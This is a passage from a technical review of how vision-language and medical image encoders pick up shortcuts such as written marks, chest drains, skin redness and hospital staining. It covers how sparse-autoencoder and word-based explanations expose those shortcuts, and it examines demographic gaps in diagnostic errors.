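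Averaging the weights over many pictures can reveal a shortcut in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten strongest concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". Bhalla and colleagues then checked the pictures by eye and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed the women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

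The weights can also be edited. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The remaining accuracy suggests that other words still carried some information about glasses.

SpLiCE's reconstructions work well for zero-shot classification, but they are often no closer to the original embeddings, by cosine similarity, than reconstructions from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the gap between reconstruction and original to non-semantic information, such as lighting or camera angle. That explanation may be too generous, because the reconstruction also leaves out anything the vocabulary doesn't name. Adding the names of ImageNet's classes to the dictionary raised accuracy on ImageNet considerably. A faint mark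 from one scanner would be left out too, so someone looking for shortcuts among the concepts could miss it.

### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder removes the need for a vocabulary by learning its own dictionary. It rewrites an internal vector x as

$$x=\sum_{i}a_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

where v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i(x) is how strongly the feature is active in this picture, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes all the activations in one step from x. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary together to make ε small while keeping most activations at zero, for instance by allowing only the k largest to stay.

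In *From What to How*, Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues trained such autoencoders with 30,000 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. They applied the autoencoders to the class token after the last layer, just before the model turns it into the embedding.

The learned features come without names. To name feature j, Dreyer and colleagues collect the pictures that activate it most and average their embeddings from a second encoder, Mobile-CLIP-S2. With x̄_j for this average and t for the embedding of a candidate label, the fit is

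$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar{x}_j,t)-\cos(\bar{x}_j,t_{\text{empty}})$$

Subtracting the similarity with an empty text corrects for pictures that match any text fairly well. The best-fitting label becomes the feature's name. In a ViT-L/14, this method produced 5,363 different names, while principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, produced fewer than 500.

### From a feature's name to its effect

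A feature can be active and well named without affecting the answer. The simplest way to estimate its effect is the Logit Lens, a technique from language-model research. Here, it takes the cosine L_j between the feature's direction and the text embedding. This cosine is the same for every picture, whether the feature is strongly active or absent.

Dreyer and colleagues multiply the activation by the gradient of the similarity score S, which approximates how much the score would drop without the feature. If we leave out a normalisation step, the result is

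$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}=\frac{a_j\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\big(L_j-S\cos(v_j,x)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of this picture's vector that the feature supplies. The other term is subtracted because the score depends only on the vector's direction, so every feature that points elsewhere dilutes the others.

Suppose a picture of a dog on grass is described by only two features, at right angles to each other. The dog feature has activation 3 and a Logit Lens value of 0.3 for the text "dog", and the grass feature has activation 4 and a value of 0.1. The vector's length is 5, so the score is (3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.1)/5, or 0.26. Both Logit Lens values are positive, which suggests that both features support "dog". But deleting the grass feature would raise the score to 0.30, because the vector would then point entirely along the dog feature. The gradient formula gives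 about +0.09 for the dog and −0.09 for the grass. The signs are right, but the sizes are only rough, since deleting the dog feature would lower the score by 0.16 and deleting the grass feature would raise it by 0.04.

The new method did best in deletion tests on ImageNet pictures, where a lower score is better. When the researchers switched off a ViT-L/14's features in order of estimated importance, the average score over the first ten steps was about 0.17 with activation times gradient, 0.20 with the Logit Lens and over 0.25 with a random order. Multiplying the Logit Lens value by the activation did nearly as well at deletion but worse at insertion. The Logit Lens did best when the importance estimates came from randomly chosen pictures instead of pictures of the relevant class, presumably because it doesn't depend on the choice of pictures.

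### Flagging features that don't fit

Once each feature has a name and an effect, a program can search for suspicious features. The first of two rules flags a feature whose effect R_j is high but whose fit s_j with every expected label is low. Dreyer and colleagues applied this rule using activation in place of effect and ImageNet's larger list of class names as the expected labels. They found features for clip art, video-game graphics, watermarks and car logos, which a list of object names would not lead anyone to look for.

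The second rule flags a feature that matters more than usual. It compares the effect in a new picture with the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of its effect over known pictures of the class:

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Values of z above 3 count as suspicious. Suppose a feature for construction machinery adds 0.001 on average to the score for "crane" in photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it adds 0.031 in a picture of a building site, z is 15.

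The researchers applied the second rule to a ViT-B/16, looking at pictures from outside a class that nevertheless scored highly for it. After checking the flagged features by hand, they counted 232 failure cases:

- 76 came from words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 came from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 came from text in the image.
- 57 came from spurious cues, things that often accompany an object without being part of it.

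The compound nouns fit the bag-of-words problem, since the encoder can respond to "Egyptian" or "cat" alone. The test for spurious cues also used 50 artefacts that other researchers had found in ImageNet, and it isn't clear whether the 57 include them.

Dreyer and colleagues then measured how well several encoders separated true members of each class from the misleading pictures, using either text queries or linear probes trained on ImageNet embeddings. Text queries were more robust to spurious cues, while probes did much better with ambiguous words and text in images. A probe learns from labelled pictures which meaning of an ambiguous word such as "crane" the class uses, but it also learns whatever else those pictures have in common, which can include spurious cues. The same framework exposed a colour cue in a melanoma classifier when applied to a skin encoder.

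The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the researchers found the ambiguous cases by looking for mistakes that text queries make. This puts text queries at a disadvantage, much as CounterAnimal disadvantages whichever model helped to select its pictures. The known ImageNet artefacts may also disadvantage probes trained on ImageNet.

Better wording helped with some of the failures. The table shows the change in AUROC for separating true class members from misleading pictures.

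| Cause of failure | Adding a template such as "an image of a" | Using a fuller class description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

A user who searches a general archive for "mole" should therefore get better results by adding that it is a mark on the skin. None of these rewordings removed the spurious cues, which makes sense if the cues appear with the objects in the training data.

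### How far to trust the names

Mobile-CLIP-S2, which names the features, is also a contrastive image-text encoder. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect it too. Suppose a feature responds to the written word "spider". If Mobile-CLIP-S2 also responds to text in images, it will name the feature "spider", and the first rule won't detect the problem. The pictures that activate a feature most are better evidence of what it represents than its name, but a person has to inspect them.

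Most of the 17,455 features with enough data for analysis also had low clarity, meaning that their top pictures had little in common. Clarity correlated strongly with activation (0.75), so the features most likely to affect a prediction were usually easier to interpret. But the writing features that Liu and colleagues found show that a feature with low clarity can still be meaningful.

### Biases planted in chest X-rays

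The most direct test of a word-based explanation is to plant a bias and see whether the words reveal it. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, did this with a relative of SpLiCE that Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter had proposed in 2023. It explains a classifier instead of a single picture. A linear probe trained on image embeddings has a vector of coefficients β, and the method approximates it with word embeddings t_i:

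$$\beta\approx\sum_i c_i\,t_i$$

If the probe detects an enlarged heart, a large positive c_i means that the word points towards disease.

Bertolini and colleagues used 1,000 chest X-rays, balanced by sex, and embeddings from CLIP and from UniMedCLIP, a medical encoder. In the first and easier test, they blurred or brightened the images of either the ill or the healthy patients and added words such as "blurred" and "dark" to the vocabulary. When the images were blurred, CLIP's explanation gave more weight to "blurred", but UniMedCLIP's barely changed. Both explanations responded to the brightening. The results were therefore mixed, although Bertolini and colleagues count the test as a success.

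They then made male patients more common among the ill and less common among the healthy, in steps of up to 25%. This should have raised the weight of "male" and lowered that of "female", but neither changed much. "Female" pointed towards disease more than "male" did, the opposite of the planted bias.

One possible reason is that the probes never used the patient's sex. The study doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't report whether error rates came to differ between men and women. But a further check suggests that the words "male" and "female" captured patients' sex poorly. The X-rays that the method picked as most typical of each word were a poor match for the patients' recorded sex, and both encoders tended to score X-rays higher with "male" regardless of the patient's sex. An embedding can contain information about sex along a direction that matches neither word, so a word-based explanation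 that doesn't mention sex is no evidence that a classifier ignores it. SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary has the same weakness. A probe trained on patients' recorded sex would be a better check.

### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

Learned dictionaries avoid that problem, but their features may exist only in the dictionary and not in the encoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they trained recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, and the top-k type, which Dreyer and colleagues use, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. All four types still explained 71% of the variance in the vectors, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

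Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. These did nearly as well as normally trained autoencoders on automatic ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better at targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). The team didn't run these baselines on CLIP, but the result weakens any argument that features must be real because they have sensible names. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that even autoencoders trained on a randomised model can score highly on automatic interpretation.

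Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, did this for vision and language models, including CLIP's ViT-B/16, and found that the dictionaries differed between runs. They attribute this to the encoder's single step, which gives only approximate activations and so misdirects the training of the dictionary. Their alternative, ConSDL, computes the best activations for each image separately. It improved the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6%, and between activations by 35.9%, over the average of six existing methods.

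In simulations by Choi and colleagues, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features (0.90 for dictionaries). Retraining is therefore a useful test when the true features are unknown. But runs can also agree just because they share a starting point. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), that is the only reason one earlier design, the "archetypal" autoencoder, appeared more stable.

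*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compared five autoencoders trained on SigLIP 2 and found that the features that contributed most to the reconstruction were nearly identical in all five, while the rarely used ones varied widely. This supports using autoencoders to find common cues, such as text or a typical background. A mark that one scanner leaves on a few hundred X-rays is more likely to be among the unstable features, which one run may find and the next may miss. Keeping only the features that recur across runs would remove many false findings, but it could also discard the feature for that mark.

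## Hospital equipment, annotations and colour as cues in medical encoders

Medical images contain many traces of where and how they were made. Researchers have found several cases in which medical encoders, or classifiers built on them, used these traces to make a diagnosis, and have measured how much this hurt performance.

### Written marks and COVID-19

Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed. They took 342 X-rays of patients with the disease and 193 of patients without it from a GitHub collection compiled from many sources. They added 2,597 X-rays from a single hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the pandemic and therefore negative. They then trained a linear classifier on the PubMedCLIP embeddings.

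The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly. On the more varied GitHub X-rays, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 patients who didn't have it (40%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

BiLRP, which splits the similarity of two images into contributions from pairs of regions, showed that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients largely by the writing on them. Heat maps showed that the classifier also relied on these marks. Marks on the GitHub X-rays counted as evidence for the disease, and marks in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH X-rays, counted against it.

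A linear classifier can easily take over such a fault from the encoder, because its output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x)+\theta$$

Suppose there are only two training images, a COVID-19 case with weight 1 and an NIH negative with weight −1, and θ is 0. A GitHub X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 has a similarity of 0.7 to the first image and 0.6 to the second, so the output is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, a false positive. If the same X-ray had the NIH mark in its corner, its similarity to the second image might be 0.8, and the output would be 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1.

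Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how the encoder learned. But their training data also encouraged it, since 94% of the negatives and none of the positives came from the NIH. Anything that identified the NIH images, including their exposure or sharpness, would have been a useful cue. The researchers tested their repair, which removes channels that respond to text, on CLIP but not on PubMedCLIP, so it is unclear how many of the ten false positives the marks caused.

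### Red skin and missed melanomas

In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP embeddings to separate melanomas from other skin lesions. Two of the sparse features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. Their average contributions were only 4.9% and 2.8%, but adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

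The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so a developer who monitored just that average could overlook that the model missed 21 more of every 100 melanomas. AUROC might hardly change either, because lowering all scores together does not affect it.

The correction left the encoder unchanged. Let w be the classifier's coefficients and d the direction in which redness moves an embedding. If a redder picture moves the embedding by a distance s along d, the classifier's score changes by

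$$\Delta f=s\,(w\cdot d)$$

The encoder determines s, and the classifier determines w · d. Dreyer and colleagues estimated d by comparing images that strongly activated one of the red features with images that weakly activated it. They then added random amounts of d to the training embeddings and trained a new classifier. If the random amounts have mean zero and variance σ², they increase the average squared error by σ²(w · d)², so training pushes w · d towards zero. If w · d shrinks from −0.4 to −0.1, a shift of 2 lowers the score by 0.2 instead of 0.8.

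With the new classifier, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The feature that Dreyer and colleagues had targeted now counted slightly in favour of melanoma. They consider this valid if the redness is in the lesion itself, since some melanomas lack dark pigment. The original test tinted the whole photograph, including the lesion, so part of the lost accuracy may come from distorting colour that a dermatologist would also use as evidence.

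### Chest drains in six encoders

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six medical encoders on zero-shot diagnosis, which requires no trained classifier. For each disease, they compared an X-ray's similarity to "Chest" followed by the disease name with its similarity to "Chest No Findings". The table shows AUROC for these diagnoses on MIMIC-CXR, and for small neural networks that predicted patients' characteristics from the embeddings.

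| Encoder | Six findings, average | Collapsed lung | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BioViL-T | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| BioViL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

To test for the drain shortcut, they used 25,596 X-rays from another collection, NIH-CXR14. In one group, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and in the other, none did. They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how many of the flagged patients are really ill as the threshold varies. Since this depends on how common the disease is, they adjusted it:

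$$\text{AUPRC}_{\text{adj}}=1-\frac{\log \text{AUPRC}}{\log \text{AUPRC}_{\text{chance}}}$$

The chance value is the AUPRC expected from guessing, which equals the share of patients who are ill. The adjusted figure is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If one patient in ten is ill, an AUPRC of 0.2 becomes 0.30 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.60.

Five encoders did better on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. At that disease rate, a gap of 0.30 corresponds to twice the AUPRC. The abstract reports a gap for all six encoders, but the results section lists CXR-CLIP as an exception. This doesn't show that CXR-CLIP is robust, because it did no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs on MIMIC-CXR.

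The gaps may come partly from the size of the lung collapse rather than from the drain itself. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, so patients with drains probably tend to have larger collapses, which are easier to see. To separate the two explanations, researchers could edit the drain out of an X-ray and keep everything else the same.

All six encoders were also poorly calibrated. For MedCLIP, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, every probability was close to 50%, although only about 10% of the patients had a collapsed lung. This is probably because the softmax lacked a large scale factor. With a scale factor of 1, similarity scores of 0.30 and 0.26 give a probability of only 51%. MedCLIP and CheXzero still ranked patients fairly well, but a doctor could make little use of their percentages.

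Performance differed between age groups similarly across the encoders. Differences by sex and race were smaller, except for Asian patients, whose results varied widely. The test contained few positive cases among Asian patients and among those aged 18 to 25, so the figures for both groups are uncertain. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear grouping by sex, race or age, even though the small networks could predict all three. Sourget and colleagues point out that an encoder may contain such information without using it for diagnosis.

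### Probes inside MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes to MedCLIP's frozen image network, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. The final probe detected collapsed lungs in NIH-CXR14 with an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. This gap is smaller than the one they cite for a network trained on labels, which scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

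However, this comparison provides little evidence about reliance on drains, because Pedersen and colleagues also sorted the patients without a collapsed lung by drain, so either everyone in a group has a drain or nobody does. If a drain added the same amount to every score, the order within each group would stay the same, however large the amount. The effect would appear in pairs where only one patient has a drain, such as a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain and a patient with a drain but no collapse.

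Pedersen and colleagues don't report results for mixed pairs, in which only one patient has a drain, but their overall AUROC of 0.839 limits the possible results. Given the group sizes, the probe could have ranked both kinds of mixed pair correctly about 85% of the time, which would suggest no reliance on drains. It could also have ranked them correctly 95% of the time when the ill patient had the drain and 64% of the time when the other patient did. Sourget and colleagues' gaps are harder to interpret for the same reason, because they don't specify how they divided the patients without a collapsed lung.

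The drain labels are also unreliable. People had labelled drains only for patients with collapsed lungs, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network to label the rest, and Pedersen and colleagues reused its output. When they inspected five images, they found a visible drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. The network also labelled 46% of the patients without a collapsed lung as having drains, which seems high, so many of those labels may be wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues found other faults in the public data, including an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

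Their results on PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays from two makes of machine, contain better evidence of a shortcut. In the training data for collapsed lungs, 88% of the positive cases came from Philips machines, while the negatives came about equally from both makes. The final probe's AUROC was 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on images from the other make and 0.875 overall. The overall figure is higher than the other two because the probe did better on pairs of images from different makes. The group sizes imply that it ranked a Philips image with a collapsed lung above an image without one from the other make about 95% of the time, compared with 80% when both images came from Philips.

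Pedersen and colleagues trained another set of probes on the same PadChest images to detect enlarged hearts. The positive cases were split almost evenly between the machines, and the overall AUROC of 0.905 lay between the figures for each machine, 0.893 and 0.917. Both tests used the same frozen encoder, so the apparent scanner shortcut probably came from the probe's training labels. But the test set had only 82 collapsed lungs, four of them X-rayed on the second make of machine. The hospital may also have used the Philips machines for sicker patients, whose X-rays differ in other ways.

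The intermediate probes were meant to show where in the network shortcuts arise. In earlier experiments with planted cues, noise spread across an image affected the early layers, while a small coloured square affected the later ones. In MedCLIP, confidence that a lung had collapsed rose sharply from the thirteenth block, which Pedersen and colleagues consider consistent with a local cue such as a drain. This is weak evidence for a shortcut, because confidence also rose for ill patients without drains, and the visible edge of a collapsed lung is itself a local feature.

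### The hospital's signature on tissue slides

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences remain visible in the digital slide. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, helped to develop PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how strongly these differences affect encoders. BIFOLD reported in June 2026 that a classifier could identify the hospital a slide came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the embeddings of 20 pathology encoders. Every encoder had robustness problems, but large ones trained on varied data and those trained with text did best.

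CONCH is a good test case because it is also one of the most accurate pathology encoders. It had the highest average AUROC of 19 encoders across 31 tasks in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined how much the hospital affects its embeddings. For each patch of tissue, they found the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, at average distance d_same, and the five most similar with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, at average distance d_diff. The patch's margin is

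$$\frac{d_{\text{diff}}-d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{diff}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

Suppose a tumour patch is at distance 0.20 from tumours in other hospitals and 0.30 from normal tissue in its own. The margin is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital affects the embedding more than the diagnosis does. The table gives results for lymph-node tissue, diagnosed as tumour or normal. The accuracies come from a vote among each patch's nearest neighbours.

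| Encoder | Hospital identified | Diagnosis correct | Median margin | Patches with zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 95.4% | 97.1% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 91.3% | 97.1% | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| MUSK | 98.3% | 95.8% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 97.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

The first three encoders were trained on images and text, and the others on images alone. CONCH shares the highest median, but the hospital matters at least as much as the diagnosis for more than a fifth of its patches. MUSK does much worse, so training with text doesn't guarantee robustness. DINOv2-B was trained on everyday photographs, yet the hospital can still be identified from its embeddings 91.2% of the time, so an encoder evidently doesn't need medical training to capture the hospital's signature.

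Most of these encoders support accurate diagnosis in this test because the classifier has examples of both diagnoses from each hospital. Errors can arise when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. BIFOLD describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), a study of ten encoders, found that the embeddings clustered more by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), similar patches with a different diagnosis but from the same hospital often caused the diagnostic errors in that study.

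Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. Across three datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from the same hospitals as the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new hospitals or patient groups. The margin requires hospital labels, and it ranks encoders in nearly the same order as a simpler test that measures how easily a classifier can identify the hospital (a correlation of −0.94). Its main advantage is that it shows which patches are at risk.

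The effect on individual patients can be large. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, predicted the outcome of bowel cancer from the embeddings of eight image-only encoders. Each of the 2,875 patients had two slides, one prepared and scanned in the UK and the other prepared in Norway and scanned on five machines. With six of the encoders, 85% to 91% of patients on average kept the same predicted outcome when the slide or scanner changed, compared with about 75% with Hibou-L. Some disagreement between the British and Norwegian slides may be legitimate because they hold different slices of the tumour, but the five Norwegian scans show the same slice.

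Henriksen and colleagues then changed only the training of the model that reads the embeddings. They penalised it for giving different scores to the same tissue on different scanners, and added a contrastive loss that pulled its internal vectors for the same spot closer together. Agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight encoders, and accuracy usually improved too. For predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the method raised AUROC with Virchow2 from 0.63 to 0.73. It requires slides scanned on several machines. In the PathoROB study, standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for hospital differences also reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

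### Watermarked X-rays

One experiment suggests that training on reports can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five diseases and stamped symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. The symbols matched the patient's diseases on nine out of ten stamped X-rays and stood for the diseases the patient didn't have on the rest. Palepu and Beam trained a CLIP-style model on these X-rays with their reports, and an ordinary network of the same design on the X-rays with disease labels. They then trained both further on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols.

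The table shows average AUROC for test images without symbols, with each symbol on the images of patients who have the disease, and with each symbol on the images of patients who don't.

| Model | No symbols | Symbols on ill patients | Symbols on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained network | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Label-trained network, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
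| CLIP-style model, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP-style model, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The label-trained network relied on the symbols almost completely, even after further training. The CLIP-style model relied on them less, and after further training it ranked patients correctly more often than not despite misleading symbols. Palepu and Beam attribute this to the detail in the reports. Patients with the same disease have the same symbol, so the model needs other features to match each report to its X-ray.

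However, the CLIP-style model received a new classification layer for the further training, while the label-trained network kept its old one, which had learned to depend on the symbols. A new layer might have helped that network too. Before further training, the CLIP-style model's AUROC with misleading symbols was 0.165, far below chance, so the symbols usually influenced its predictions more than the disease did. Training on reports reduced the shortcut in this experiment, but the encoder still relied heavily on it.

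### Encoder or classifier

The formula from the melanoma correction, Δf = s(w · d), helps locate the fault in each case. In zero-shot classification, the text encoder sets w, the difference between the embeddings of the two labels. A zero-shot shortcut must therefore come from the pair of encoders, and a user can change it only by rewording the labels. Palepu and Beam's zero-shot result is the clearest example, because their test sets differ only in the symbols. Sourget and colleagues' drain gaps would be another example if they don't merely reflect the size of the collapse.

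When someone trains a classifier on the embeddings, the labelled training data determine w. The melanoma classifier became much less sensitive to red backgrounds without any change to WhyLesionCLIP, so the harmful part of that shortcut was mostly in the classifier. Much of the scanner effect that Henriksen and colleagues reduced was also in the classifier. In the COVID-19 case, both the encoder and the data contributed, because PubMedCLIP made the written marks prominent and the mix of hospitals made them useful to the classifier.

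The choice of encoder also matters, since some encoders lost much more accuracy than others when Grisi and colleagues gave them all the same biased labels. A classifier can easily use a cue that moves the embedding a long way, but it needs larger coefficients and more examples to use a sign of disease that moves the embedding only slightly.

A hospital could test whether the encoder or the classifier causes the errors by keeping the encoder frozen and training a second classifier on data in which the cue is equally common among ill and healthy patients. If the errors disappear, the first classifier's training data caused them. If accuracy stays low for patients without the cue, the embedding probably holds too little information about the disease itself.

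Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the encoder, since otherwise every new classifier needs its own correction. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applies this approach to ten pathology encoders. A hospital's staining signature is reasonable to remove because it has no diagnostic value. Removing other cues is harder to justify, because redness within a lesion can be a sign of melanoma, and an encoder that no longer registered chest drains couldn't help a radiologist look for misplaced ones.

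## Unequal diagnostic errors across patient groups

An encoder with a high overall AUROC can still miss a disease more often in women than in men. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, call such a difference an underdiagnosis disparity. It is the difference between two groups' false-negative rates for a disease, or between their false-positive rates for the label "no finding", where a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy.

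### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a model gives these scores for a disease, and the hospital treats a score of 6 or more as positive. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 |
| Group B | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 |

The model misses one of the five ill patients in group A and two of the five in group B. The false-negative rates are 20% and 40%, so the underdiagnosis disparity is 20 percentage points. The model also raises one false alarm in group A and none in group B.

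The AUROC is 0.96 in both groups because, in each group, the model scores the ill patient higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. Group B's scores are the same as group A's but shifted down by two points, so a threshold of 4 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A. If the model had ranked group B's patients poorly, no threshold would fix the problem.

### CheXzero and three radiologists

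Yang and colleagues tested the chest X-ray encoder CheXzero on about 859,000 images from five collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Only two of the collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race. They compared the encoder with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images.

CheXzero's AUROC was 0.938 for pleural effusion, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart). It matched or outperformed the radiologists on these findings. But its false-negative rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did, especially between combined groups such as white men and Black women.

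On MIMIC-CXR, the encoder wrongly chose "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and more often still for combinations of these groups, such as Black women. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. As in the example above, groups with more of these errors had fewer cases where the encoder wrongly reported a finding.

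Yang and colleagues used the PadChest collection to test many more findings. They chose 48 that each appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of these findings and reached 24.1 points for the finding "multiple nodules". The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

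A second image-text encoder, KAD, gave similar results. An ordinary network trained on disease labels had larger gaps between patient groups than CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR test images, but generally smaller ones on the other four collections. Training on reports therefore doesn't prevent these gaps, and it isn't their only cause.

### Small groups, repeated patients and uncertain labels

The comparison with radiologists relies on very few patients in some groups. About 5% of the CheXpert images are of Black patients. If the 666 test images are similar, they include about 36 images of Black patients and about 15 of Black women, and only those with the disease count towards the false-negative rate. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶. These probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent observations, in which case more resamples would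 make the p-values smaller without adding any patients.

The gap in false-negative rates also depends on the operating point, because a reader who misses few patients in any group can't have a large gap. The radiologists made yes-or-no decisions, while the researchers chose CheXzero's threshold to maximise the sum of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients. Comparing them at the same overall false-negative rate would be fairer.

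Chance could also explain many of the smaller gaps on PadChest. If a finding appeared in 51 women and 51 men, and the encoder's true miss rate was 30% for both groups, a gap of more than 5 points would still appear by chance about six times in ten. For multiple nodules, the reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points is far too narrow for a total of 102 images. With equal numbers of women and men, it should extend at least 12 points in each direction. The large and consistent age gaps are much harder to attribute to chance.

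MIMIC-CXR has far more images, but they come from 61,927 patients, with nearly six each. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) assigned race at random in a test reported in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*. Counting repeated images as separate patients still made 52% of the differences in false-positive rates look significant (p < 0.05), and resampling whole patients lowered this to 5%. A 20-point gap between groups of more than 25,000 images is still too large to be chance. However, the group sizes show that Yang and colleagues used the whole collection, including the images CheXzero was trained on.

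Wrong labels alone can create a gap in measured error rates between groups. Suppose a model misses 20% of ill patients and correctly clears 80% of healthy ones. If 10% of the patients labelled ill in one group are in fact healthy, the measured false-negative rate in that group is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. Such a gap is a real possibility in MIMIC-CXR, because software extracted its labels from reports. The CheXpert test labels and the PadChest labels used for the 48 findings came from doctors.

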